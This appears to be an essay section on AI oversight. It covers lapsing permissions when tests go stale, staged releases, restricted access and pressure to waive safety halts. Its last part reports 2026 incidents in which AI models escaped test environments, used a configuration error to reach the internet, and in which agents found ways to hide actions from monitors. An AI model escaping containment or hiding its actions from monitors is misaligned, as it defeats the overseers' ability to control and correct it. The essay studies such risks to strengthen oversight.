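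### When permission lapses

An alarm requires someone to act, but overseers can easily treat the absence of an alarm as permission to continue. That is reasonable only while the last informative test is recent enough. Once that test is too old, permission should lapse until a new one shows that the system is still within its limits.

The operator can calculate the latest date to begin restoring the earlier version. Suppose the latest reading shows a fall of one point. By the equivalence bound calculated earlier, the true fall could be as large as 2.9 points. If the loss grows by a point a week, it could reach ten points 7.1 weeks after that reading. Restoring the earlier version takes three weeks, so it has to begin within 4.1 weeks of the reading.

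If the operator has agreed in advance that permission lapses automatically, it can wait the full 4.1 weeks for another informative reading. If it needs two weeks to decide, it has to begin the discussion after 2.1 weeks.

The same rule applies to capabilities. In the earlier example of a test suite with a 16-hour limit, permission would lapse in month 3.9, even though the test in month 3 had raised no alarm.

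The rule also has to state which activities stop. For the travel assistant, these might be bookings. For an AI developer, they might be further training or the use of a new model in research. Work on a better test should continue, since only a new test can restore permission. Thurgood's policy similarly allows urgent repairs and security fixes during a halt.

### Limiting exposure when no test works

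Sometimes no available test can detect the change, so overseers have no test result to justify renewing the permission. They can then limit how much harm an undetected change could do.

*Staged release* limits the number of people a faulty update affects. Google describes a service that must work 99.999% of the time, so it can fail completely for only 26 seconds a month. No engineer could respond that quickly. But if a faulty update first goes to 1% of users, it takes 43 minutes to use up the same budget.

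But a small group provides less evidence. If only 1% of the travel operator's customers used a new version, it would answer about ten questions a week, too few to reveal a rare fault. Staged release also protects less against a dangerous capability, because a single attacker among the first users might cause serious harm.

For that risk, narrower permissions are more useful. Shah and colleagues propose restricting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted users and approved uses. Permissions can also limit the system itself, for example by letting the travel assistant suggest flights but not pay for them.

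If updates cause the decline, updating less often gives people more time. Making half as many updates of the same size could slow the decline from one point a week to half a point, and the budget that failed would then work. Combining the same changes into fewer, larger updates would not help. Google Cloud (2018) suggests temporarily releasing less often, or including fewer changes in each release, while engineers improve their tests and their ability to reverse a bad release.

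### Pressure to continue

The main objection to lapsing permissions is that they are expensive and managers will waive them. A halt has an immediate cost, while the harm it prevents might never have happened. Stelling and colleagues found that some AI companies had already weakened their safety commitments in later versions without clear justification.

Companies can reduce this problem by setting the condition before they know whom it will affect. Under Thurgood's example policy, a team whose service exceeds its error budget over four weeks must stop releasing changes, apart from the stated exceptions, until the service meets its target again. If people disagree about the calculation or the required action, the chief technology officer decides. Google's *Implementing SLOs* adds that everyone with a stake in the service must approve the target beforehand, and that the people responsible for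 meeting it must agree it is achievable.

A written condition makes a waiver visible, but the company can still rewrite the condition. Outside enforcement may help. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own safety framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Such a fine may also be small compared with the cost of delaying a major model. Tests prepared in advance could do more to reduce the pressure to waive a halt, because a halt that ends after a week of testing is easier to accept than one with no clear end.

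Developers paused work in 2026, usually after a warning. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns.

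OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it explained in detail why it was resuming. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of AI agents tried to escape from the company's restricted environments and found several ways out. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on October 1. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

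This is better evidence than a period without incidents, because the agents were looking for flaws and found some. But OpenAI announced the restart only on October 23, too late for outsiders to question the evidence beforehand. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws they found that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

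In November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment without waiting for an alarm. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

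Anthropic's delay resembles a lapsed permission because training will not start automatically in January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security, although smaller-scale research continues during the delay. But Anthropic judges its own progress, and it also loses out by waiting. A published list of required test results would make it harder for the company to relax the standard in January.

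Anthropic is also introducing a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Two weeks is barely enough for a time-horizon evaluation like METR's, so the wait protects against a dangerous change only if Anthropic has a suitable test ready when training ends and extends the wait if the test is unfinished.
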